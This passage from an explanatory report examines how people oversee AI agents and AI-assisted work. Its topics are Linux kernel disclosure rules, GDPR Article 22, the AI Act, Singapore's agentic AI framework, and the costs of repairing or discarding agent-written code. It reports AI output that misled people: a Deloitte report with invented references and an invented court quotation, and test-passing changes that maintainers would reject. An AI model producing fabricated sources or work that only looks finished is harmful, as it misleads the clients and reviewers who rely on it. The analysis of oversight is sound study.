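Contributors had mostly ignored the tag. Only 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in the development of Linux 7.3, or about 10%, carried it. Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics code, guessed at the meeting that roughly 90% of contributors now use language models. If 90% of the changes were AI-assisted, a change without the tag would still have an 89% chance of being AI-assisted. Airlie's guess was about people rather than changes. But even if only half of the changes were AI-assisted, a missing tag would lower the chance only from 50% to 44%,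 so a maintainer could learn almost nothing from it.

Some contributors didn't know about the rule, and others feared a backlash against people who use AI. Engineers at a company with a rule like the one reported at Amazon would probably answer even less honestly, because they could also avoid a delay by saying nothing. The company could check its own tools' logs, which a volunteer project can't do, but those logs wouldn't include what an engineer had asked a chatbot on her phone.

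The kernel developer Laurent Pinchart opposed dropping the tag without a replacement. He argued that a rule makes the project's expectations clear, even if some people cheat, and he feared that submitters would now resist maintainers' questions about AI. Torvalds replied that he expects people to understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use.

Pinchart's worry is reasonable, but the project has not abandoned disclosure. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* points out that the guidelines on generated content stayed in place. The project still asks contributors to explain which tools they used, which parts of the patch the tools affected and how they tested the result. An honest answer is much more useful than a tag because it can show the maintainer where to look first, though a dishonest contributor can omit it as easily as a tag.

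### Requester, reviewer, approver and the person who pays

When something breaks, "the person responsible for the change" could mean the requester, the reviewer who looked for faults in it, or the approver who had the authority to accept or refuse it. Somebody else may bear the consequences.

| Role | Amazon's reported rule | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Junior or mid-level engineer | Submitter |
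| Reviewer | Senior engineer | Submitter, other developers and automated tools |
| Approver | Senior engineer | Maintainer, then Torvalds |
| Bears the consequences | Shoppers, the company and the engineers who repair the fault | Linux users and the developers who repair the fault |

It is risky to let the person who requested a change approve it, because she wants the change and, if she described the task badly, may not notice that the agent followed her mistake. GitHub already prevents authors from approving their own pull requests. But when a coding agent has its own account, the agent is formally the author, so the person who gave it the task could approve the work as if she were an independent colleague. When GitHub launched its coding agent in May 2025, it barred developers from approving pull requests they had asked the agent to create. This restriction only helps in projects that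 require an approval before merging, and it doesn't ensure that the second person reads the code.

Separating the reviewer from the approver also has drawbacks. A reviewer may find a serious fault but have no power to stop the release, and an approver may sign off based on a review she hasn't read. Under the rule reported at Amazon, the senior engineer would do both jobs. It would be clear whom to ask after an outage, but nobody would notice if she started skimming the code she approves.

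The people harmed by a mistake often have no part in the decision that caused it. Amazon's shoppers had no say in the change that locked them out of checkout. The main reason to name a decision owner is that an approver who is not accountable for mistakes can save herself time in ways that harm those people.

### Moral crumple zones

Naming someone can also put the blame on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares some human operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. These operators take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over what happened, and this protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators thought a valve had closed when it was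 stuck open, because a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Public accounts still put much of the blame on the operators.

Amazon attributed the March incident to "user error" by an engineering team. It had also blamed user error for an AWS disruption in December 2025, which it traced to wrongly configured access permissions, according to GeekWire. Amazon argued that this could have happened with any tool. That may well be true, but if the engineer in March had no easy way to see that the wiki was out of date, calling it user error blames someone who was badly placed to prevent it. But Amazon also admitted that its systems had let the error spread too far, and it did not publicly name the engineer, so this is a doubtful example of scapegoating.

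The usual reply to Elish's worry is that a named owner has a reason to check. The break-even rule for reviews helps to show when this is right. As before, p is the chance of an error and d the chance of catching it. Let e be the effort that careful reading costs the reviewer, and B what she personally stands to lose if she approves a faulty change. Careful reading is worth her while when:

p × d × B > e

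Suppose 2% of changes are wrong and a reviewer values the effort of reading one carefully at $2.50. If careful reading catches 60% of errors, she has a reason to do it once she stands to lose more than about $208 for approving a bad change. An anonymous reviewer may stand to lose nothing, so putting her name on the decision can make her check properly instead of glancing. But if she would catch only 10% of errors, because she has too little time or information, she must stand to lose $1,250 before careful reading is worthwhile. When her chance of catching an error is close to zero, no threat is large enough, and she can either sign and hope for the best or protect herself by refusing nearly everything.

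Naming an owner therefore raises B but does not change d. A senior engineer who has to sign 40 changes a week may end up as Elish's crumple zone, with a signature that helps the company find someone to blame but does little to prevent the next outage.

### Conditions for real ownership

Jarmak advises teams to assign people responsibility only for what they can control. For a decision owner, control means having the authority to refuse, enough time, good evidence and the competence to judge it.

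A reviewer can have authority on paper but not in practice. Kernel maintainers clearly have real authority, since a patch they reject does not enter the kernel through them, but the physician named on a Utah renewal lacks it. In a company, a senior engineer may have the formal right to block a change and still give way because her manager wants the feature released on Friday. A firm can check its records for refusals that held despite a deadline. If it finds none among thousands of changes, either the work was excellent or its reviewers lack real authority.

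Reviewers with full authority to reject code can still run out of time to read it. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that the kernel developer Lorenzo Stoakes gave up some of his work reviewing memory management code in November 2026. He cited the growing pressure on his inbox and estimated that poor AI-generated work made up "pretty much half of what I see, if not more". He could reject all of it, but he still had to read enough of each patch to know that it was bad. His share of the work will fall to the remaining reviewers, who were already few. The kernel's requirement for a reproducer and a tested fix moves some of this effort back to submitters, if they comply.

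Those two items also serve as evidence, because a maintainer can run a reproducer before and after applying the fix to see whether the bug is gone, without trusting the agent's description. Amazon's engineer apparently had less evidence. An AI tool that showed the wiki page behind its advice, with the date of the last edit, would have given the engineer a reason to ask the team that runs the system. The Wharton article recommends forcing agents to cite up-to-date sources.

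Competence is harder to define. Torvalds told the Prague meeting that the real problem was people who know neither the kernel nor how to use the tools, and he suggested giving their patches low priority. Yet in the same month he used a language model to understand a reported bug in code that he found too obscure to follow himself. A test program then confirmed the bug and found three more, all dating from 2013. Torvalds was in a much stronger position to sign than a newcomer relying on the model's explanation alone would have been, because he had decades of experience with the kernel and a test that did not depend on that explanation.

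Asking the owner of a change to explain it is a reasonable test of competence, and kernel maintainers already use it. But they ask by email, so a submitter can paste the question into a model and send back its answer. A company can avoid this by asking its engineer in person, with the agent switched off.

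## European and Singaporean rules: when human review counts

Suppose a German bank uses an AI agent to process applications for personal loans. The agent gathers each applicant's income, debts and payment history, calculates a score and recommends approval or refusal. A clerk then confirms or changes the recommendation. In a typical month, the agent recommends refusing 300 of 1,000 applications, and the clerk changes three of those recommendations. EU law restricts decisions that no person has really made, so the bank needs to know whether the clerk's confirmation counts as a human decision. Singapore's government has published voluntary guidance on the same problem.

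### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reads the article as a prohibition in principle, so a bank must comply even if the applicant doesn't object.

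A fully automated decision is still lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A bank that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

The bank can therefore comply in two ways. It can give the clerk a real part in every decision, so that Article 22 doesn't apply, or it can let the agent decide alone under an exception and have a person reconsider the refusals that applicants contest. The first option takes 250 hours a month for 1,000 applications at 15 minutes each, which is more than one full-time clerk works. The second takes 60 hours if a fifth of the 300 refused applicants contest the decision and each case gets an hour.

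The cheaper design misses some mistakes, because applicants contest a refusal only if they suspect something is wrong, and nobody contests a loan that the agent should have refused. The bank must also show that an exception applies, and it may struggle to call automated refusal "necessary" if its own clerks decided the same kind of loan a year earlier.

### The SCHUFA judgment

The leading case on Article 22 is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that sells scores predicting whether a person will repay a loan. After a lender refused a woman a loan because of negative information from SCHUFA, she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

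The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could avoid Article 22 by describing its score as preparation. The applicant also couldn't get an explanation, because SCHUFA wouldn't owe her one and the bank generally wouldn't know how the score was calculated.

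Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the Court took its finding about banks' reliance on the score from the German court's description. A lender that could show it often departs from the score might therefore get a different result. The judgment didn't make SCHUFA's scoring unlawful. According to the law firm Michalsons, the Court sent the case back to Wiesbaden for the court there to decide whether a national exemption allows the scoring.

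The judgment concerned an outside agency, so applying it to a bank's own agent is an inference. Part of the Court's reasoning is weaker here, because the bank both calculates the score and makes the decision, and can explain both. But the Court's main point was that an output with a determining role in a loan decision can itself be the decision, and there seems little reason for that to depend on whether the output comes from an agency or the bank. A bank that calls its agent's recommendation "advisory" makes much the same argument as SCHUFA did.

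### A clerk who confirms 297 of 300 refusals

The clerk's 99% confirmation rate suggests, but doesn't prove, that the agent is making the decisions. If the agent were right in 99% of its refusals, a careful clerk would confirm about as many. Who is making the decisions depends on whether she would have decided differently without the recommendation.

The bank could find out by giving her 100 files that the agent wants to refuse and having her record her own decision before she sees the recommendation. If she refuses 95 of them independently and later confirms 99, the recommendation has changed about four outcomes. If she refuses only 60 independently, it has changed about 39, and the bank would find it much harder to argue that she makes the decisions. This test would be better evidence than the confirmation rate, though it wouldn't settle the legal question.

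The SCHUFA judgment doesn't define how much a person must do. The most direct official answer comes from the EU's data protection authorities, who wrote in 2018 guidelines that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If she routinely applies the computer's result without any actual influence on it, the decision is still automated. By this standard, review by a clerk who sees only the score doesn't count, even if the software lets her change it.

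In April 2023, an appeal court in Amsterdam found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in deactivating drivers whom its software suspected of fraud. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU ruled that a person affected by an automated decision must get an understandable explanation of how the system used their data. A clerk who can't get such an explanation is also badly placed to question a refusal, although the ruling doesn't address the reviewer's role.

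### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The EU AI Act adds separate duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Under the amended timetable, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. The loan agent falls under the earlier date, and the GDPR applies to it both before and after that date.

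Article 14 mainly sets duties for the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider must design the agent so that a person can oversee it effectively. The clerk must be able to understand what the agent can and can't do, notice when it behaves oddly and interpret its score correctly. For example, the screen could warn her that the agent has had little data on self-employed applicants. The design must also help her remain aware of automation bias and allow her to disregard or reverse a recommendation and to stop the agent safely.

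Article 26 requires the deployer, here the bank, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. These are close to the conditions for real ownership of a code change, although Article 26 doesn't mention time. One clerk handling all 1,000 applications would have less than ten minutes for each, so "support" should reasonably include a second clerk.

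When a remote biometric identification system finds a match, for instance between a face in a station and a watchlist, at least two competent people must separately confirm it before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum work where they consider it disproportionate. The requirement applies only to remote biometric identification, so one clerk can review a loan decision.

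Neither article sets a minimum detection rate. A provider can warn the clerk about automation bias, but the survey by Wu and colleagues gives little reason to expect warnings to work. The bank could therefore have a trained clerk and a working override button and still fail under Article 22, because the clerk almost never influences the result.

### Singapore's framework for agents

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives more specific advice for agents. It recommends human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent, and cases in which the user has asked for approval. A loan refusal is presumably high-stakes, although the framework's examples are healthcare and law. *New Governance Frameworks Offer a Roadmap for Managing Risks* (2026), a summary by the law firm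 Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the framework as voluntary and non-binding.

The first version, which IMDA published in January, recommended regular audits of human oversight but did not specify what to measure. The May version suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. It warns that a low override rate may indicate rubber-stamping and that short response times may indicate fatigue or automation bias.

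For the loan clerk, response time is probably the more useful measure, because she can't read a twelve-page file in eight seconds, however accurate the agent is. A long response time is weaker evidence, since she may have been away from her desk.

IMDA also advises denying an action by default when the approval system fails, for instance when no supervisor is available. For the bank, denying the agent's action should mean that the loan application waits. If the bank refused the loan instead, a staff shortage would lead to an automated refusal, which Article 22 restricts.

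In one of the framework's case studies, the private banking subsidiary of the Singaporean bank OCBC uses agents to draft memos on where customers' wealth comes from, and people check the documents and approve the result. IMDA describes the system as decision support that makes no credit decisions by itself. In the EU, that description wouldn't be enough for the human review to count if such a memo almost entirely determined whether a customer got a loan.

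In another case study, Dayos, a company that automates office software, lets an agent resolve 60% of its internal IT tickets, such as password resets. A reviewer audits a selection of these afterwards. For another 30%, the agent proposes a solution and an engineer must approve it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes, but Dayos plans to reconsider some of these as safeguards improve.

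### Earning autonomy under the Singapore Consensus

The 2026 Singapore Consensus makes this gradual relaxation of human approval a general principle. Its companion report on agents recommends that people make decisions at defined points, matched to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. Users can relax the approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable. The Consensus is a scientific document with no legal force. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI companies, universities and government institutes, produced it after a meeting in Singapore in May.

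Article 22 of the GDPR has no exception for accurate systems. Even if the bank's agent made no detectable mistake in 10,000 applications, the bank would still need a contract, a law or explicit consent to let it decide alone. Utah could relax review of prescriptions in stages because the state had agreed to suspend some of its own rules, but a German bank and its regulator can't agree to suspend the GDPR.

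Reliability is also hard to demonstrate in lending. The bank sees whether approved applicants repay, but it never learns whether those it refused would have repaid, so its main evidence about refusals is how often the clerk agrees with the agent. If she approves the agent's decisions without checking them, the agent appears 99% reliable, and the bank may relax review because the existing review was poor. The bank could get better evidence by lending to a small random share of the applicants the agent recommends refusing, but it would have to accept some losses.

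The texts differ in legal force and in whom they address:

| Text | Status | Addressed to | What it expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Binding | The organisation responsible for the decision | No solely automated decision with significant effects unless an exception applies |
| EU data protection guidelines, 2018 | Official advice | Organisations that use automated decisions | A reviewer with authority, competence and the relevant data |
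| AI Act, Article 14 | Binding, from December 2027 for credit scoring | Provider | A system that a person can understand, override and stop |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Binding, from December 2027 for credit scoring | Deployer | Competent reviewers with training, authority and support |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | Organisations that deploy agents | Approval at important points and audits of the reviewers |
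| Singapore Consensus | Voluntary | Developers and deployers | Review matched to risk, relaxed as agents prove reliable |

### Green's objection: a duty people can't perform

All these texts assume that a person can provide useful oversight under the right conditions. Green (2021) questions this assumption in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He examined 41 policy documents that call for such oversight, including laws, proposals and guidelines, and concluded that most research shows people can't reliably perform the oversight these policies expect.

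Green argues that the policies can therefore do harm. A requirement for human review makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable, so an agency adopts a system it would otherwise have rejected. When the system makes a mistake, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who was supposed to catch it. The legal duty thus helps create what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. In the loan example, the bank might buy a poor scoring agent because a clerk will "check everything", and then blame her for its mistakes.

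He proposes two steps before a public agency may use an algorithm for important decisions. The agency must first justify in writing why the algorithm is appropriate, with evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public must then be able to review this justification, which needs democratic approval before the agency can start using the algorithm. If the evidence is missing, people should make the decisions without the algorithm.

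Green wrote about government, though he notes that much of the analysis also applies elsewhere. A bank could adopt the evidence requirement by testing clerks alone, the agent alone and both together on old loans with known outcomes. If the clerks and agent together did worse than the agent alone, the bank would find it hard to justify the clerks' review as quality control. Democratic approval is harder to transfer, because voters don't normally approve a private bank's software. A financial regulator could examine the evidence instead, but that would be expert supervision rather than the public decision Green wants.

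Green may be too pessimistic about some kinds of review. People caught far more in Yan's experiment than in Anthropic's. That is a good reason to test a particular kind of review before relying on it, rather than assume that all review fails.

Rejecting the algorithm can also lead to worse decisions. Green cites evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants, although he also lists many that proved inaccurate or biased. If the bank's clerks do worse alone than the agent does, sending every application back to them could increase wrong refusals. His rule works best when the existing process is reasonably good, or when the agent's errors are serious enough to outweigh its advantages.

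### Why keep a person who misses errors?

Human review catches errors, but it also allows exceptions. Suppose the agent refuses a woman because she had no salary for eight months while she was having cancer treatment. She has since returned to her old job. The agent may have followed its rule correctly, so a clerk looking for mistakes would find none. But the woman can explain why the rule fits her badly, and a clerk with enough authority can make an exception.

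Green accepts that this discretion is valuable, because an algorithm can't adapt its rules to unusual circumstances and people often have no meaningful way to inspect or challenge its decisions. But discretion can also be unfair, since clerks may make exceptions for applicants who resemble them or are confident on the telephone. Organisations adopt algorithms partly to avoid this. The bank should record the reasons for exceptions and check whether some groups receive them more often.

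When applicants have a right to contest a decision, they bring the problem to the clerk, along with evidence the agent didn't have, so she doesn't need to catch most errors in a stream of 1,000 files. A low detection rate is therefore a weaker argument against this kind of review than against routine confirmation. But the person hearing the case needs time and must be free to disagree with the agent.

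Small details of the process can take away that freedom. If the clerk can confirm a refusal with one click but must write a page to change it, she will probably confirm most of the difficult cases. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests asking people for a written reason before they approve or reject. The bank should ask for a reason of the same length either way, so that agreeing with the agent is no longer the easier choice.

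## Agent-written code changes: correct or discard

When a reviewer rejects an agent's work, somebody has to decide what happens to it. Suppose the online shop asks a coding agent to add discount codes to its checkout. The agent opens a pull request that changes 120 lines. The reviewer tests it and finds that the discount disappears if a customer changes the basket after entering the code, so she rejects the change.

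The shop now has four choices. A developer can edit the code and ask a colleague to check the result. The agent can repair its own code using the reviewer's comment. It can also start again in a new session, with a clean copy of the project and a better description of the task. Or the shop can take the task away from the agent and either have a developer write the feature by hand or do without it. The money already spent on the rejected change can't be recovered, so it shouldn't affect the choice.

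### The cost of an accepted change

Suppose an hour of a developer's time costs $60. One repair costs $6, made up of $1 for running the model and five minutes of review. A fresh start costs $8, because the model has to write everything again and the reviewer has to read it all. Reviewers accept 40% of repairs and 64% of fresh starts. If every attempt costs c and has the same chance a of acceptance, the shop needs 1/a attempts on average, so:

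expected cost per accepted change = c / a

Repairing a change costs $6 per attempt and reviewers accept 40% of repairs, so each accepted change costs $6 / 0.40 = $15. Starting again costs $8 per attempt, but reviewers accept 64% of the results, so each accepted change costs $8 / 0.64 = $12.50. Repair would be cheaper if reviewers accepted more than 48% of repairs, which might happen if they could tell the agent exactly what to fix.

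The choice also depends on where the fault is. If the checkout only fails to recalculate the discount, a developer can add the missing line and have a colleague check it. This takes ten minutes in total and costs $10, which is less than either option for the agent. If the agent stored the discount on the web page instead of with the order, the customer would see the same symptom, but a developer would have to rewrite half the change, perhaps for $25. The reviewer therefore needs to find the cause before deciding.

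### When to stop trying

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so a failure doesn't change the next attempt's chance of success. In practice, a failure is evidence that the task is too hard for the agent or that the description is wrong. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) cites figures for the coding agent USEagent, which solved 33.2% of its tasks at the first attempt and 49.5% within five fresh attempts. If the attempts had been independent, it would have solved 86.7% within five.

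The shop therefore needs a rule for stopping. Each attempt costs c and has a chance a of saving the shop H, the cost of writing the feature by hand. Another attempt is worthwhile only if:

a × H > c

If writing the feature by hand costs $30 including review, an $8 fresh start is worthwhile only if its chance of success is at least 27%. Suppose the agent can do four in five such tasks, with an 80% chance of success per attempt, and can never do the rest. The first fresh start then has a 64% chance of success, the second has 36% if the first fails, and a third has 11% if both fail. The shop should allow two fresh starts and then give the task to a developer.

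Under this policy the feature costs $17.84 on average, more than the $12.50 that the simple formula gives, but an agent with no limit would never finish 20% of its tasks. If the feature is worth only $20 to the shop, that value replaces H, the required chance rises to 40%, and the shop should drop the task after one failed fresh start. If reviewers are already overloaded, c should also include the delay each extra attempt causes to other changes.

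### How often projects accept agents' changes

In practice, acceptance rates vary widely by agent and type of change. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by five agents in popular GitHub projects. Maintainers merged 71.5% overall, with rates ranging from 43% for GitHub's Copilot to 83% for OpenAI's Codex. The agents worked on different projects and tasks, so these rates don't rank them by ability. Maintainers merged 84% of documentation changes but only 64% of bug fixes and 55% of changes meant to improve performance.

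The reasons for rejection matter more for the choice between repair and discard. Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600 rejected pull requests, of which 562 were still accessible:

| Main reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| No meaningful response from a person | 228 |
| Another pull request already did the work | 142 |
| Failed builds or tests | 99 |
| Incorrect or incomplete code | 34 |
| Unwanted feature | 24 |
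| Other reasons | 35 |

Repairing the 142 duplicates and the 24 unwanted features would have wasted money, however good the code was. The record doesn't show whether the code was faulty in the 228 changes that nobody answered.

Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, excluded pull requests without any human comment and then read 353 rejections by hand. Clear failures by the agent explained 36%, workflow reasons such as duplicates and inactivity 31%, and the remaining 33% had no visible reason. However, a study by Hindi and colleagues, summarised in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), found that code that doesn't work was the dominant problem where reviewers had commented on the code. A firm that wants to learn when repair is worthwhile should have its reviewers record a reason, even a single word.

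Many accepted changes also needed correction first. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 pull requests written with Claude Code in early 2025 with 567 written by people, matched by author and project. Maintainers merged 83.8% of the agent-written pull requests and 91.0% of the human-written ones. Of the merged agent changes, 45.1% were edited further before merging, most often to fix bugs. The rate for human changes was only slightly lower, at 41.5%, so needing correction is hardly a sign that agent-written code is worthless.

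Peralta and colleagues found visible help from reviewers in only 15.4% of merged changes. They counted a change only if the agent revised it after a reviewer's feedback or the reviewer edited it directly, whereas Watanabe and colleagues counted any later edit, including the author's own. In Peralta's 56 cases, the agent revised the change in 28 and a reviewer edited it in the other 28. Projects evidently use both methods, but nobody counted the repairs that failed, so the shop can't take the 40% and 64% in its calculation from these studies and has to measure them itself.

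### Changes that pass the tests

Automated tests are easy to run, but a maintainer may still reject a change that passes them. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how well such tests predict a maintainer's decision. Four maintainers from three open-source projects judged 296 AI-written changes without knowing who had written them. The changes addressed 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to grade fixes for real software problems.

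The maintainers also judged 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. After adjusting for this, METR estimated that the maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards.

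METR doesn't claim that agents can't meet the maintainers' standards. The agents had one attempt and no chance to answer comments, the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, and the maintainers couldn't run their usual automated checks. But the result shows how easily a firm can underestimate its costs. If the shop's 64% were a test pass rate and reviewers accepted half of the changes that passed, a fresh start would cost $25 per accepted change.

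The 68% acceptance rate means that maintainers rejected about a third of the fixes their own projects had once accepted, so a rejection can depend on who reads the code. Before the shop discards a working change over style, it could ask a second reviewer. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) also cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes in which merging was a poor indicator of the code's later quality.

### Repair against a fresh start

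*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) tested how well Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 repair their own code. After accounting for the extra computation repair requires, the gains were often small and sometimes absent. Repair worked much better when a stronger model explained what was wrong, which suggests that the models struggled mainly with that explanation. Feedback from people also helped GPT-4.

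Two experiments repeat the comparison with newer models on short programming problems. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) allowed up to eight retries on 378 problems, and *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) allowed five attempts on 164.

| Model | Solved with repair | Solved with fresh attempts | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 68.8% | 74.9% | Verma |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 73.5% | 77.8% | Verma |
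| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.0% | 82.0% | Verma |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% | Arimbur |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% | Arimbur |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% | Arimbur |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% | Arimbur |

For the weakest models, fresh attempts did better than retries that showed the model its failed program, but this advantage disappeared or reversed for stronger models. Verma attributes this to anchoring, where a model that sees its failed program tends to make small edits to it. Between 33% and 68% of these retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. Anchoring does less harm when the first attempt is nearly right, which happens more often with strong models.

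The advantage of repair in Arimbur's experiment is less certain. With Llama 3.3 70B, repair solved four more problems than the alternative, and the two methods used different randomness settings. Repair used less than half as much text for that model, but it stopped at the first success, while the alternative drew five samples. The results on when repair works are more useful. Two rounds of repair produced at least three quarters of the total gain. Models eventually fixed about 77% of undefined-name errors, but only about 45% of errors where the program ran and gave a wrong answer. The shop's vanishing discount is one of these harder errors, because the program doesn't crash.

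A third experiment, on longer agent tasks, supports what Olausson and colleagues found about good explanations. In *FLARE* (2026), a separate model diagnosed failed runs and guided the repair. With one try each, guided repair solved 14.1% of the failed tasks, compared with 7.8% for a fresh start without diagnosis. The agent also wrote about 45% less text, although this doesn't account for running the diagnosing model. Both rates are low, which is a further reason to limit retries.

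### How far back to go

Correcting an agent comment by comment may make its work worse. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave 15 models six kinds of task, either in one complete instruction or spread over several messages. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions were spread out, and models that made an early mistake generally didn't recover. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the drop to a failure to understand what the user wants, rather than a lack of ability. Either explanation favours putting everything the comments have revealed into one new instruction.

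Yang goes further and argues that clearing the failed attempt from the agent's context, the text it works from, always helps, but the evidence is too weak for that claim. A vendor's agent solved 76.1% of SWE-bench problems at the first attempt and 81.2% within three consecutive attempts. If the attempts were independent, the second figure would be 98.6%. Yang attributes the gap to the failed attempts left in the context. But USEagent fell short of the independence prediction by even more with fresh attempts, so the vendor's gap could also arise because the problems left after the first attempt are harder. Verma's experiment is better evidence, though only for small models. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) traces repetition in small models to the text of the failed action, not to the error message. As a compromise, a new session could therefore include the reviewer's finding and leave out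 the rejected code.

Rewinding a failed run by only a few steps often leaves the original mistake in place. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed runs by agents that used 2025 models in *Failure as a Process*. Half of the runs had made their decisive mistake by step 7 and were past recovery by about step 12, but half showed no outward sign of trouble until about step 16. Someone who notices a problem at step 16 and rewinds to step 13 would still keep a mistake made at step 7.

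The tools mostly favour repair. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), six of nine coding agents in which the model directs the work only revise their previous attempt, so a fresh start depends on the user. Anthropic's *Best practices* for Claude Code says that performance declines as the context fills up, and that the model may forget earlier instructions. An unofficial guide, also titled *Best Practices*, recommends rewinding and starting fresh with a better prompt after more than two corrections on the same issue. No experiment has tested that number on large projects, but it fits Arimbur's finding that later rounds add little.

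### When deleting the code is not enough

Discarding a pull request is easy because nothing outside it depends on it yet. Undoing the agent's work may be harder if it has also run commands or if a faulty change has gone live. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's rewind function restores files changed with the agent's editing tools. It doesn't reverse shell commands, database changes, pushed code or emails, according to *Claude Code Checkpointing and Rewind*, an unofficial summary from SkillsMP.

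Suppose the reviewer had missed the vanishing discount. The shop releases the feature on Monday and discovers the fault on Thursday, after 4,000 orders. In 600 of them, the customer entered a valid code and still paid full price.

The shop should start with a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state. Restoring Monday's code stops further overcharging within minutes, but it would be a mistake to restore the database too, because that would also erase 3,400 correct orders. Rollback works well for code and settings, but for live records only if nobody has added anything worth keeping since the error.

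The 600 overcharges need compensating actions, which are new actions that offset the effects of earlier ones. The shop refunds each difference and sends a corrected receipt. The original charge stays in the records, and a customer who noticed it may still be annoyed. The shop needs a log that shows which orders the fault affected. It also has to record each refund against its order number, or a program that crashes halfway and restarts may refund some customers twice. An agent can prepare the refunds, but they should get a separate check because all 600 payments depend on one judgement about the cause.

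Other work may also have used the wrong orders. Monday's sales report overstates revenue, and a second agent may have used it to decide that discount codes don't attract customers. Quarantine means holding back such outputs until someone has checked or recalculated them. The shop marks the report as unreliable, stops other agents from reading it, and traces what they have already produced from it. If there is no record of which outputs used the wrong orders, it is safest to hold everything produced from sales data since Monday. Quarantine should begin as soon as the shop discovers the fault, because the longer it waits, the more work may depend on the wrong orders.

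### Deloitte's corrected report

In 2025, Deloitte Australia had to correct a report that its client had already published. The client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), had commissioned the report on part of the welfare system for about A$440,000. The report was dated 4 July. A welfare academic noticed errors and told a journalist, and DEWR sent the allegations to Deloitte and demanded an answer the same day.

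Deloitte admitted using AI in a report for a government department (Tadros and Karp, 2025, *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*). The report cited academic references that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. On 3 October, three months after the date on the original, a new version appeared on the department's website with more than a dozen false references and footnotes removed and the reference list rewritten. Deloitte (2025) apologised to the department in a letter of 14 October. According to CFO Dive, it refunded just over A$97,000, or about 22% of the contract's value.

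Replacing the file was a kind of rollback, and the refund compensated the department. Neither reached people who had already read or cited the first version. Tadros and Karp write that the department quietly uploaded the new version before a long weekend, so those readers had little reason to look for it. Deleting a false reference doesn't show whether the sentence it supported is true. Somebody has to find a real source for that sentence or remove it too, so correcting a long document can take nearly as much work as writing a reliable one.

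### Choosing what to do with rejected work

The more it costs to check each attempt, the fewer attempts are worth making. If the reviewer needed 25 minutes to check each version of the discount feature, a fresh start would cost $27 and would have to succeed 90% of the time to be better than $30 of work by hand. Cheap, reliable tests allow more attempts if they test what the reviewer cares about.

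| Where the fault is | Trust in the rest | Side effects | Cost of checking | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One known place | High | None | Low, a few lines | A person edits it |
| Several places, each with a clear explanation | Fairly high | None | Low, mostly automated tests | The agent repairs it, for two rounds at most |
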